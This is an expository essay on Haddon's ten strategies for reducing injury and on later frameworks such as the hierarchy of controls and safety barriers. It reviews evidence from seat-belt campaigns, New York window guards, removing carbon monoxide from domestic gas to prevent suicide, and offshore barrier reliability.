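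The eighth strategy raises the injury threshold by making the target more resistant. Immunisation is the standard example. Haddon also mentions buildings that can withstand fires and earthquakes, and salt for people who work in great heat. The strategy does not help much against tigers, though keepers can be vaccinated against tetanus, one possible consequence of a bite.

A hard hat could be classed as a barrier or as a way of making its wearer more resistant, and Jensen thought in 2007 that both readings were defensible. He counted Haddon among those who treat personal protective equipment as a barrier, but in his later paper he thought Haddon seemed to put it under resistance. The surgeon's gloves support classing it as a barrier. A glove leaves the skin as easy to cut or infect as before and protects only while it is worn, whereas a vaccinated surgeon stays resistant with bare hands.

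### Once the damage has begun

The last two strategies deal with damage that has already happened. The ninth is to begin countering it, as when rescuers free trapped miners. The tenth is to stabilise, repair and rehabilitate whatever the hazard has damaged. The two differ mainly in whether the damage is still growing. If a tiger bites a keeper, driving the animal off and pressing on the wound to stop the bleeding belong to the ninth strategy, while later surgery and physiotherapy belong to the tenth. Haddon placed the reattachment of severed limbs under the ninth strategy, although it is a repair, presumably because a severed limb does not survive for long.

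Jensen and colleagues left the tenth strategy out of their exercise, and the students struggled to find examples of the ninth in materials handling. One example they found was an emergency exit that let hospital patients and staff leave before they breathed too much smoke. The exit could equally be an example of separation. It counts as countering damage only if people have already begun to inhale the smoke.

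### What each strategy can promise

Setting an upper bound on the harm requires a limit on what reaches the target, and only some of the ten strategies can provide that limit.

| What it can promise | Strategy | What it acts on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on harm | 1. Prevent creation | Amount | Another hazard takes its place |
| A cap on harm | 2. Reduce the amount | Amount | The stock grows again, or nobody knows what the remainder can do |
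| A cap on harm, if something ends the release | 4. Modify the rate or place of release | Rate | The release continues unnoticed |
| A cap on harm, if the amount also has a limit | 7. Modify basic qualities | Quality | The hazard does damage in a way the change did not affect |
| A lower likelihood | 3. Prevent release | Release | The lock opens, and the full amount comes out |
| A lower likelihood | 6. Interpose a barrier | Contact | The barrier breaks, or someone removes it |
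| A lower likelihood | 8. Make the target more resistant | Resistance | More arrives than even the raised threshold allows |
| A smaller exposed group | 5. Separate in time or space | Contact | People return, or the hazard travels further than expected |
| Less lasting loss | 9. Begin to counter the damage | Damage already done | Help comes too late |
| Less lasting loss | 10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Damage already done | The damage is beyond repair |

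Barriers are the hardest strategy to place in the table. A barrier can cap harm completely while it holds, and a designer who could prove that it always holds could move it to the top, but that proof is usually missing. Suppose a factory stores 100 litres of a poison beside a stream, and the tank has a one-in-ten chance each year of bursting and releasing everything in it into the water. The average loss is 10 litres a year, and the worst burst releases 100. A wall that holds back 99 bursts out of 100 lowers the average to 0.1 litres a year, but the worst burst still puts 100 litres into the stream. If the factory instead stores only 10 litres and builds no wall, the average is 1 litre a year, ten times as much as with the wall, but no burst can release more than 10. The factory could also do both.

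Some barriers only weaken what gets through. A lead apron, for example, lets a fraction of the radiation pass. It caps the dose, but only if the source has a known maximum and the apron stays on.

Resistance similarly works better when combined with a limit on amount. A higher threshold alone makes damage less likely, but if the amount that can arrive is also kept below that threshold, there is no damage. Separation limits the number of victims rather than the harm to each. If a zoo never allows more than two keepers within reach of the tiger, one attack can injure at most two people.

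A measure's classification also depends on what one calls the hazard and the target. Jensen and colleagues found that vagueness on these two points caused much of the disagreement in their exercise. Their tables put ventilation under different strategies. Charging forklift batteries in a ventilated place appears under preventing creation, with a fire as the hazard. Ventilation that keeps flammable gas too thin to burn appears under preventing release, and ventilation that carries diesel exhaust away from miners appears under separation. In 2007 Jensen put the ventilation of flammable vapour under moderating the hazard, his version of reducing the amount.

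He gives several more such cases. Reinforcing the dikes of New Orleans makes the target more resistant if the target is the dikes, but improves a barrier if the target is the city. Vents that blow open in an explosion modify the release of gas and also help the building withstand the explosion. An insulating coat on a steel beam is either a barrier against heat or part of a more resistant beam. How a measure is classified doesn't change what happens in the flood or the fire. If the dike breaks, the city floods under either description, so a planner estimating how bad a flood could be needs to know how much water there is and how high the ground lies.

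Which strategy a measure falls under depends heavily on how we describe what it does. Haddon listed pasteurisation under preventing release, which fits if release means live germs leaving the dairy. But heating milk kills germs, so pasteurisation also seems to reduce the amount of the hazard.

### The order is not a ranking

The strategies run in order from before the hazard exists to after it has done damage. Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies*, the conference version of the paper, called this a "logical sequence". Readers easily mistake it for a ranking by merit. Jensen's later paper, for instance, describes preventing the hazard's creation as Haddon's first priority.

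Haddon warned against using the list as a formula for particular cases, each of which has to be judged on its own partly unique merits. He offered it as an aid to thinking, teaching and reviewing programmes. The list helps people find and compare means once they have chosen a goal, such as fewer injuries at work, but it cannot settle whether to pursue that goal. He added that the analysis concerns ways to reduce damage, not causes.

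His remarks on polio show that an earlier measure is not always better. Closing swimming pools kept children away from the virus, which is separation. Vaccination works later in the causal sequence, since the virus reaches the child but does no harm. Yet vaccination was more effective, and it kept working without anyone having to keep changing their behaviour. Haddon introduced the term "passive" for protections that work without any action by the people protected. Runyan and Baker point out that most of the ten strategies lead to passive measures.

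Baker and Haddon proposed tests for choosing among the options that are unrelated to position in the list. They rejected the saying that a measure is worth it if it saves just one life, since the same money might save several lives elsewhere. They preferred passive protection wherever it was feasible. They also insisted that remedies should not be chosen according to the importance of a cause. Drivers' attitudes may cause many crashes, but changing those attitudes may not be the best way to save lives.

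The sequence does limit the choice in one respect. As the energy grows compared with what the target can withstand, the later strategies stop working one after another. A glove, a tougher body and a good surgeon can all reduce the harm from a kitchen knife, but none of them would have saved a Bikini islander standing near a nuclear explosion. The remaining options were to move the islanders far enough away, to explode something much smaller, or to hold no test.

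### The Haddon matrix

The Haddon matrix, another of his planning tools, is now better known than the ten strategies. It is a table with rows for the phases before, during and after an event, and columns for the human, the vehicle (or vector) and the environment. Planners fill the nine cells with possible measures and can add rows for the results and their costs.

He filled in one matrix for an industrial machine. He put shielding for the moving parts in the cell for the vehicle before the event, and an automatic shutoff that works when the machine has caught a worker in the cell for the vehicle during the event. He listed making workers better at avoiding injury and teaching them how to respond once injured in the human column, and better supervision under environment. He considered the ten strategies a "different, and in many respects more satisfactory" analysis. The matrix shows when a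 measure acts and on what, but not what it does to the hazard. A shield and a lower operating speed would both belong in the cell for the vehicle before the event, although only the lower speed reduces the machine's energy. Unlike the ten strategies, however, the matrix has an obvious place for workers' skill.

### Twelve strategies, or nine

W. G. Johnson published a list of twelve strategies in 1975 for the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a method of safety analysis. Fred Manuele reviewed the earlier lists in a 2003 book and arrived at nine. Jensen compared these lists with Haddon's and one by the safety engineer C. Ray Asfahl, then proposed nine strategies of his own. The lists correspond as follows, matched by what each strategy does.

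| Haddon (1980) | Johnson (1975) | Manuele (2003) | Jensen (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent creation | No separate entry | Avoid introducing the hazard | Eliminate the hazard |
| 2. Reduce the amount | Limit energy; prevent its buildup | Limit the amount; prevent buildup | Moderate the hazard |
| 3. Prevent release | Prevent release | Prevent release | Avoid releasing the hazard |
| 4. Modify rate or place of release | Release slowly; channel the release away | Slow the release | Modify release |
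| 5. Separate in time or space | No separate entry | Separate in time or space | Separate the hazard from the target |
| 6. Interpose a barrier | Barriers on the source, in between, and on people | Interpose barriers | Separate the hazard from the target; use protective equipment |
| 7. Modify basic qualities | Substitute a safer form of energy | Substitute something less hazardous; modify shock-concentrating surfaces | Moderate the hazard |
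| 8. Make the target more resistant | Raise the injury threshold | No entry | Improve resistance |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Ameliorate | No entry | Expedite recovery |
| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Rehabilitate | No entry | Expedite recovery |
| No entry | No entry | No entry | Help people perform safely |

Much of the difference between the lists is in how finely they divide the same measures. Johnson's three entries for barriers are useful to an engineer deciding whether to put a guard on the machine, in the aisle or on the worker. Manuele was interested in designing systems, which may be why he stopped before treatment and repair. Johnson began with limiting energy and had no entry for never creating it. Jensen thought this was perhaps the most important difference from Haddon, because elimination has become the most preferred strategy worldwide.

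Jensen's mergers make it harder to identify which measures put a bound on harm. "Moderate the hazard" covers both reducing its amount and changing its quality, and his examples include limiting the distance that a welder can fall from a bridge and roughening a slippery floor. A net that limits the fall also limits the energy of the landing, while roughening the floor makes a fall less likely but no softer. His "separate" similarly covers both distance and barriers, which fail in different ways.

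### The hierarchy of controls

Most safety professionals use a shorter list, the hierarchy of controls, which, unlike Haddon's, is meant as a ranking. Jensen describes the order in recent American national standards: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less hazardous, engineering controls, warnings, administrative measures such as procedures and training, and personal protective equipment. Measures that depend on people's behavior come last because people are usually less reliable than equipment.

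Jensen objects that the hierarchy is meant both to classify measures and to rank them by effectiveness. He points out that a substitution may reduce a hazard greatly or hardly at all. In a noisy room, a warning sign on the door does not protect anyone's hearing by itself. People also need ear protection kept in a convenient place, training in how to wear it, and enforced rules. Ranking the sign above the ear protection makes little sense when the two work together.

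He therefore separates the classification from the ranking. He sorts his nine strategies into three priorities, elimination, engineering and administrative methods, but does not rank strategies that share a priority. In 2007 he placed resistance under human effort and behaviour, although his examples included earthquake-resistant buildings, but in the later paper he moved it to engineering.

He claims more than he needs to when he says the scheme treats all the engineering strategies as equally effective. A design team can sensibly consider them side by side, but they are not interchangeable. A smaller chemical store and a better lock on a large store are both engineering controls, but only the smaller store limits how much can escape. The standard hierarchy doesn't make this distinction either, so a company could follow it by always choosing engineering controls over warnings and still not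 know the size of the worst accident it could have.

### Does the list leave anything out?

Haddon claimed that his ten strategies encompass "literally, all measures actually or theoretically available" to reduce damage from any environmental hazard. The obvious challenge to this claim is the strategy Jensen added, helping people perform safely, which includes training, warnings, procedures, and equipment designed to reduce users' mistakes.

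The challenge came out of the student exercise. Jensen and colleagues asked whether a worker's failure to wear required steel-toed boots is a new hazard or the failure of a control. They decided it was the failure of a control, and that Haddon's article seemed to support this. But they noticed that the ten strategies cover the boots and have no clear place for the act of wearing them. Two years later Jensen included "compromised hazard controls" in a list of hazards, with failing to follow a safety-critical procedure as an example. This reverses the earlier decision and has an awkward result. If a worn cable is itself a hazard, then replacing it eliminates a hazard, and ordinary maintenance moves to the top of the ranking even though the electricity is no less dangerous.

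Most of Jensen's examples of helping people fit somewhere in Haddon's list. Carbon monoxide alarms, with training to leave when they sound, separate people from the gas. A cover over a foot pedal prevents a release by keeping an accidental step from starting the press. Raising a workbench so that an assembler doesn't have to bend over it reduces the strain on the neck. Jensen also suggests giving a power plant operator some stimulating work to stay awake through a quiet night shift. This measure doesn't belong to any one strategy, because an alert operator might prevent a release, slow one down, order an evacuation or call for help.

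Haddon's claim can still hold if it is about how damage can be reduced, not what people can do to reduce it. To cause lasting damage, a hazard must exist in some amount, leave its source and reach a target that cannot withstand its kind and strength. The damage must also go unrepaired. Any measure that reduces the damage must change at least one of these conditions, and the ten strategies cover them all. Training changes them too, but only through what the trained person does. The list is complete in this sense for much the same reason that Gibson's list of energies was, but again, a complete list is not necessarily useful. A design team could work through all ten strategies and never ask whether the controls are confusing.

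For that reason, Jensen's addition improves the list as a checklist but does not show that Haddon missed a way of reducing damage. The addition also needs care in the table of promises, because helping people perform safely can guarantee no more than the strategy it supports, and often guarantees less. For example, training makes a keeper more likely to check the lock but does not change the number of tigers behind it.

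## What the evidence says about acting on the hazard

Unlike the passive measures that Haddon favoured, an active measure works only if the people it protects do something. Baker and Haddon illustrate the difference with drinking water. Purifying a city's supply protects everyone who uses it, whereas an order to boil water protects only the households that boil it. Haddon claimed that passive measures generally work better. Runyan and Baker explain that such measures do not rely on people knowing what to do, wanting to do it, and doing it correctly every time.

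Whether a measure is passive does not determine whether it makes harm less frequent or less severe. A seat belt is active because the driver has to fasten it, but it makes crash injuries less severe. A window guard is passive for the child behind it, but it only makes falls less frequent, since a child who gets past it falls just as far. A study can therefore support Haddon's preference for passive measures without showing that those measures limit how bad an event can be.

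### Asking drivers to wear seat belts

Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, evaluated a campaign of radio and television announcements that urged Americans to wear seat belts. After 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews, he concluded that the announcements had little effect on belt use or on attitudes to it. But a broadcast reaches everyone in range, so it is hard to find a comparable group who could not have received it.

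In *A controlled study of the effect of television messages on safety belt use*, Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974), including Haddon, used a cable system designed for marketing research, with two separate cables serving households in the same community. They showed safety messages on only one cable, then compared belt use by drivers from the two sets of households. They found no significant difference. The messages were professionally made and ran many times, and Baker and Haddon estimated that a national version would cost about seven million dollars. The result doesn't exclude a small effect, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the earlier campaigns only needed better advertising.

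Carmakers also fitted their 1972 models with a buzzer and a light to remind people to buckle up, but most people found ways around them, and belt use hardly changed. The 1974 models had a starter interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats completed a sequence that included handling their belts. In the early results that Baker and Haddon report, about half of the drivers with interlocks wore belts, compared with a quarter of those without. If the interlock caused the whole difference, it got about a third of the drivers who would otherwise have gone unbelted to wear belts. But drivers were not randomly assigned cars, so part of the gap may reflect who bought a new car that year.

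The interlock made it less convenient to leave the belt off, but the belt was still not a passive measure, and nearly half of the drivers left it off. Baker and Haddon saw this as a reason to favour airbags, which inflate in a crash without any action by the occupants.

Later attempts to change behaviour did better. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt, reported in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*. After six weeks of automated messages, 41% said they now always wore one, compared with 20% of the control group. The participants were volunteers reporting their own behaviour over a short period. Police enforcement has worked on a much larger scale. The American *Click It or Ticket* campaigns combine publicity with a period of conspicuous ticketing, and *Fatal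 Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York* cites findings that belt use rose in at least 43 of the 50 participating states and territories.

An active measure can also save many lives once people adopt it. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom*, an article on the ethics of mandates, quotes US government figures that seat belts cut the risk of death by 45% and of serious injury by 50%. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates in *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* that belts saved 404,000 lives between 1975 and 2019. Haddon's claim holds up best as a claim about how many people a measure protects. Belts work well, but only for the people who wear them, and getting people to wear them took laws and police as well as advice.

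### Counting the lives that safer cars saved

The best-known figure for the benefits of acting on the hazard comes from Kahane's 2004 report for NHTSA, *Lives Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. Davis gives its total as 328,551 lives saved between 1960 and 2002. No one can count the people who would have died without the safety technologies, so the figure is the number of deaths a model predicts without them minus the number that occurred.

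A notice in the Federal Register (2015) describes the method for the next edition. The model starts from the government's records of deaths in cars that already have many of the technologies. It then uses NHTSA's estimates of each technology's effectiveness, which come from statistical analysis of real crashes, to calculate how many people would have died without any of them. In the simplest case, a technology lowers the chance of dying by a fraction *e*, and *D* people die despite having it. Without it, D/(1 − e) people would have died, so it saved D × e/(1 − e) lives. The totals are sensitive to the effectiveness estimates. If *e* is 0.45, then 55 deaths imply 45 lives saved, but if *e* is 0.35, they imply only about 30.

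The 2015 edition extended the period to 2012 and raised the total to more than half a million lives saved by 31 kinds of technology, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives the latest estimate, more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million nonfatal injuries prevented between 1968 and 2019. Much of the increase presumably comes from seven more years of driving in better-equipped cars, since the estimate for 2019 alone is about 40,000 lives. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) puts the standards' total cost at just over $1 trillion and their benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion excluding the value of lost quality of life.

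Davis credits standards that resulted from Haddon's approach to energy with saving the 328,551 lives. That is too generous, because the figure includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before any standard required it, as far back as 1960. The totals also do not measure the success of passive protection, because they include lives saved by seat belts. NHTSA attributes 404,000 lives saved to belts, equal to nearly half of its latest total, though the two estimates cover slightly different years.

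The totals also combine the benefits of electronic stability control and better brakes, which prevent crashes, with those of belts and airbags, which make crashes less harmful. An earlier NHTSA analysis isolated the reduction in harm by comparing only people who had been in police-reported crashes. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the agency used statistical models to separate improvements in vehicles from differences in drivers and surroundings. It found that the chance of leaving a crash uninjured rose from 79% in cars of the 2000 model year to 82% in those of 2008, so the share of people injured fell by about a seventh.

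### Whether drivers use up the protection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would trade the added safety for something else they wanted, such as a faster journey. Researchers call this risk compensation. *Give PrEP a chance*, an HIV prevention paper that traces the idea's history, reports that Peltzman evaluated the federal standards and concluded that they had no overall effect. In 1982 Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger version, risk homeostasis, which *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* compares to a thermostat. On this view, people have a level of risk they find comfortable, and when a device makes them safer, they behave more dangerously until they return to that level.

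The objection succeeds completely only if behaviour changes a lot. If a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, drivers would need to have 82% more equally serious crashes to cancel the benefit. If they had 10% more, the belt would still cut their deaths by about 40%. But a driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so even a modest increase in risky driving could shift some of the harm from people inside cars to people outside them. A study that compares belted and unbelted people in similar crashes would not detect this, because it does not measure whether belts change the number of crashes.

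Experiments show that protective equipment can change behaviour. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, although the helmet gave them no protection in it. Evidence from the road is less consistent. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* describes one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them.

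A laboratory finding that people take more risks does not show that more people get hurt. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reports that Olivier and Creighton's estimate of helmets' benefits barely changed when they adjusted it for possible risk compensation. *Give PrEP a chance* states that later research proved Peltzman's own result wrong. Riskier behaviour probably offsets some of the protection in some settings, but this evidence does not support the claim that it generally offsets all of it.

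### Window guards in New York

A driver can respond to a safer car by driving faster, but a toddler has little to gain from taking more risks near a guarded window. Children in New York City were falling from apartment windows in large numbers when the health department started its "Children Can't Fly" programme in 1972. *Children can't fly* (Spiegel and Lindaman, 1977) describes how the programme publicised the danger, and how hospitals and police reported falls so that public health nurses could counsel the families. The programme also gave 16,000 free window guards to 4,200 families. Carolyn Crist reports in Physician's Weekly that falls dropped by about 40% in the following years. Because families received advice as well as guards, we cannot tell how much of this first drop came from the guards, which are a passive measure, and how much came from the publicity and counselling, which are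 active ones.

The programme's success persuaded the city's Board of Health in 1976 to require owners of buildings with three or more homes to install guards wherever young children lived. Crist lists 217 reported falls in 1976, 175 in 1977 and 47 in 1980. New York City (2026) counted four falls in 2025, none fatal, compared with 24 deaths in 1976.

A long decline in one city could have other causes, such as air conditioning that lets families keep windows shut. A comparison with the rest of New York State provides a partial check. Columbia University Medical Center's *Columbia Study Shows Ethnic Disparities In Injuries Due To Falls From Buildings* reports that rates there were closer to the national average than the city's were, and that the researchers attributed the difference to the guards. The four falls in 2025 are more direct evidence, because none of the children fell past a properly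 installed device. In two cases the guard or other device was installed improperly, and in the other two there was none.

These figures show that there were fewer falls, but not that falls were less severe. In 1976, about one in nine reported falls was fatal. At that rate, four falls would more likely than not cause no deaths, so the absence of deaths in 2025 doesn't suggest that falling had become less dangerous.

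Window guards are passive only for the child, since landlords have to install them and tenants have to let the landlords in. A passive measure can thus move the burden of acting from the person at risk to someone an inspector can find. Toprani, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *New York City's window guard policy*, recount how opponents challenged the rule's constitutionality and discuss criminal and civil liability as reasons owners comply. The city still issued more than 7,000 window guard violations in the year to June 2025.

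### Taking the poison out of domestic gas

British homes in the 1950s burned gas that came largely from coal and contained carbon monoxide. Its carbon monoxide content fell from 13% in 1955 to zero in 1975, according to *A Brief Analysis of Suicide Methods and Trends in Virginia*, as suppliers changed how they made gas and then switched to natural gas. In the early 1960s, gas was the most common method of suicide in England and Wales. A report by Kensington & Chelsea Borough's medical officer, based on an analysis of 27,150 deaths, attributes 42% of male suicides and 45% of female suicides to gas.

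*The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicide by gas fell markedly among men and women of all ages as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Kreitman considered whether a change in how officials classified deaths could explain the decline, and concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely. *Suicide in Birmingham* (Hassall and Trethowan, 1972) found that the drop in the city's suicides seemed to come entirely from fewer deaths by gas.

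Unlike a window guard, this change made the event itself less harmful. Breathing the new gas did not cause carbon monoxide poisoning, whether someone inhaled it deliberately or because of a leak. The change therefore protected people even when someone intended harm, which appeals to be careful could not have done. But it only prevented poisoning by the gas supply. The gas could still explode, and a person in despair could still turn to another method.

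### Whether people switch to another means

Kreitman himself reported that suicide by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups. Lim, Buckley and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (2021). The table shows five of their cases, with the share of suicides by gas calculated from the rates they list.

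| Place and period | Share of suicides by gas at the start | Change in suicide by gas | Change in all suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −85% | −33% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 46% | −95% | −10% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 21% | −97% | +31% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 16% | −52% | −18% |
| United States, 1950 to 1970 | 6% | −97% | +2% |

In England and Wales, total suicide fell by more than nine tenths as much as suicide by gas, so other methods offset very little of the decline over those eight years. Over the longer period that Lim and colleagues used to compare countries, suicide by other methods rose by 28%. In Scotland, suicide by other methods rose by about three quarters as much as suicide by gas fell, but total suicide still declined.

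Some of these increases had causes other than switching. Suicide by other methods in the Netherlands rose two and a half times as much as suicide by gas fell, so people switching from gas cannot account for most of the rise. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* reports a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. This is as consistent with a general rise in suicide risk as with switching, though two series that both rise over time often correlate. Lim and colleagues also point to growing access to toxic medicines and cars in the same years.

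They tested for switching across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, car exhaust and medicines. If every death prevented by restricting one method were replaced by a death by another, they expected a line relating changes in the restricted method to changes in all the others to have a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that the other methods had changed for unrelated reasons. This test is weaker than it looks because their equation predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in all the others, which varied far more and for many reasons. That extra variation pulls the slope towards zero even if a good many people do switch. The fall in total suicide in England and Wales is better evidence that many people did not switch.

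Studies of bridges measure displacement more directly. Lim and colleagues cite research in which barriers reduced suicides by 86% at the sites that had them, while suicides rose by 44% at sites without them. Overall, suicides by jumping still fell by 28%. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of 20 systematic reviews, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) also found strong effects for such barriers, but they rated the quality of 12 of the reviews as critically low and that of the review by Lim and colleagues as moderate to high.

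The effect of limiting a hazard depends on where the limit is set relative to the injury threshold, as with car exhaust. After catalytic converters became compulsory in new cars in England and Wales, suicide by exhaust fell by 58% between 1992 and 1998. Japan's 1975 standard reduced the carbon monoxide in exhaust but left enough to kill, and by 1981 the rate of suicide by exhaust had doubled as car ownership grew.

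## Barriers and what they can be trusted to do

British suppliers could remove the carbon monoxide from domestic gas because their customers only wanted the heat, but an oil company can't eliminate the hazard in a high-pressure well, because the hazard is the gas it sells. The crew's safety therefore depends largely on the barriers between them and the gas. Engineers in such industries picture an accident as energy that leaves a source, gets past a barrier and reaches a target. Sklet (2006) traces this picture to Gibson and Haddon in *Safety barriers*. The material barrier was only one of Haddon's ten strategies, but later writers extended the word "barrier" to valves, alarms, inspections and rules, some of which deserve much more trust than others.

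### From Haddon's barrier to Swiss cheese

W. G. Johnson, whose twelve strategies resemble Haddon's, designed the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) for the US Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1970s. The commission, whose safety record already matched the best in private industry, wanted to cut its accident rates and risks tenfold. MORT is a diagram of questions that starts with the loss and branches downwards. If steam burns a worker, for example, the investigator asks what barriers could have stood on the pipe, between the pipe and the worker, or on the worker, and whether distance or timing could have kept the worker and the steam apart. If a barrier was missing or inadequate, the investigator follows further branches to the supervision, maintenance and management decisions behind it.

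In a paper in the National Bureau of Standards' *Rare Event/Accident Research Methodology* (1977), Johnson reports that working through the possible barriers in order had repeatedly produced new and better safety devices, and that each investigation of a serious accident found about forty possible improvements to the organisation. The method evidently makes investigators thorough, but Johnson does not compare it with any other, and a list of forty improvements does not show which would have prevented the accident.

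The psychologist James Reason came to a similar picture by studying human error. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), he and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched an accident model in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes for a plant's successive defences, and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, later suggested comparing the planes to slices of Swiss cheese, and Reason published that version in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

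In the Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator opening the wrong valve. Others come from latent conditions, such as poor training or neglected maintenance, which can go unnoticed for years. An accident may not need an active failure. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that no unsafe act by the crew contributed to the loss of either American space shuttle, and attributes both losses to management decisions made before launch.

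From 2001, Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority legally required oil companies to know which barriers they had and what each was for. But the regulator did not clearly define "barrier", and specialists disagreed about the definition, so companies found it hard to know how to comply. Sklet wrote his paper partly to solve this problem. *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk* (Yang and Haugen, 2014) reports that the energy-barrier view is still the most widely applied theory of accidents in the Norwegian oil industry, mainly because the industry handles huge amounts of energy.

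### Sklet's definitions

Sklet defines a safety barrier as a physical or non-physical means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". Preventing an event makes it less likely, controlling it limits its extent or duration, and mitigating it reduces its effects. On an oil platform, an inspector who finds corrosion in a gas pipe may prevent a leak. If the pipe leaks anyway, a shutdown valve limits how much gas escapes, and escape routes reduce the number of people a fire can hurt.

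A barrier function is what the barrier is for, and Sklet recommends naming it with a verb and a noun, such as "close flow". A barrier system is whatever performs the function. The system that closes the flow might consist of a gas detector, wiring, a valve and an operator. A system can perform several functions or share a function with other systems.

A company can own the required system and still not get the function it is meant to provide. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves that seals an oil well when the pressure gets out of control. According to a guideline widely followed in the Norwegian industry, it fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Yang and Haugen cite eleven cases in which crews on deep-water rigs activated the preventer, and only six of the wells came under control. Eleven cases is a small sample, but if the true failure rate were 1 in 100,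 the chance of five or more failures in eleven independent attempts would be less than one in 20 million. Some of those preventers may have moved as designed but failed to seal the well because they moved too late or against too strong a flow.

Sklet's definition of a barrier excludes measures that have only an indirect effect, such as testing gas detectors or training inspectors, which he calls risk influencing factors. The restriction is sensible, because almost everything a company does affects safety somehow, and a count of barriers that included all of it would mean very little.

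He recommends describing a barrier's performance by five attributes: functionality or effectiveness, reliability or availability, response time, robustness, and the triggering event or condition. An emergency valve on a gas pipe can do well on one and badly on another. If it closes but lets some gas through, it lacks effectiveness. Its reliability is the chance that it closes at all when needed. An international standard grades electronic safety systems on reliability. Systems in the lowest grade may fail up to one time in ten, while those in the highest must fail less than once in 10,000 times. Response time runs from the start of the leak until the valve has shut, and robustness is the valve's ability to keep working in a fire or explosion caused by the leak. Some barriers, such as a fire-resistant wall, need no trigger, but the valve needs one, such as a high gas reading. The trigger is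 not part of the barrier, but the valve will not close unless it receives it.

These attributes give an engineer things to examine, but no standard for how much is enough. In *What is a safety 'control'?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2026) reviewed the literature two decades after Sklet and found neither an agreed definition of a control or barrier nor a validated way to judge whether one is adequate. They describe a British professional body's attempt to reserve the word "barrier" for the most robust and reliable controls, which set no threshold, so companies can disagree about whether the same control is a barrier or only a safeguard. They also conclude that the hierarchy of controls rests more on professional consensus than on evidence. They see more promise in returning to energy and asking whether a control acts directly on a hazard with enough energy to do serious harm.

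Most of the research also comes from a few industries. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, collected 113 papers, of which Sklet's was the most cited. About 62% of the papers dealt with offshore oil and gas or transport. Engineers in those industries usually know what the hazard is and where it will come from, which makes it easier to decide where to put a barrier.

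### Barriers that people have to obey

*Risk plus barriers = safety?* (Hollnagel, 2008) distinguishes physical, functional, symbolic and incorporeal barrier systems. The table applies Sklet's account of the four kinds to a factory press.

| Kind | How it works | Example | Does it depend on someone obeying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Blocks a movement or holds something in | A fixed steel guard over the dies | No |
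| Functional | Sets a condition that has to hold before an action can go ahead | An interlock that stops the press from closing while its gate is open | No, but people may bypass it |
| Symbolic | Marks a limit that someone has to notice and interpret | A red light that shows the press has power | Yes |
| Incorporeal | Exists only in what people know | A rule against clearing a jam with the power on | Yes |

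A worker who ignores the light or the rule can put a hand between the dies immediately. Defeating the interlock takes an extra step, such as taping down a switch. This is not rare. When American carmakers fitted interlocks that kept the engine from starting until seat belts were fastened, many drivers defeated them. Software that blocks some of an AI system's answers is also a functional barrier, and people can look for ways round it.

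Following a written procedure is not enough if the procedure itself is bad. Johnson's paper in the National Bureau of Standards volume mentions a test of written procedures at a well-run organisation, in which seven out of ten failed to meet the criteria.

Functional barriers can depend on people in another way. Yang and Haugen divide them into a sensor, a decision and an action, and a person can supply any of the three. An emergency shutdown may work once someone presses the button, but that person has to recognise the emergency and be willing to stop production. Someone who hesitates over an ambiguous reading breaks no rule, but the barrier does nothing until they act.

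Engineers use "passive" differently from Haddon, who meant that a measure protects people without their having to do anything. To engineers, a passive barrier works without changing state, as a fire-resistant wall does, while an active one has to detect something and respond. An airbag is passive in Haddon's sense, but engineers would call it active because it has to detect a crash and inflate, which it can fail to do.

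### Holding back a large hazard or keeping a small one

Sklet defines a barrier so broadly that readers can miss the difference between restraining a hazard and having less of it. He describes a scheme by B. Schupp that separates add-on barriers, such as sprinklers, from inherent ones, which come from changing the design itself. Schupp's examples of inherent barriers include a thicker pressure vessel wall and a smaller inventory of material on site.

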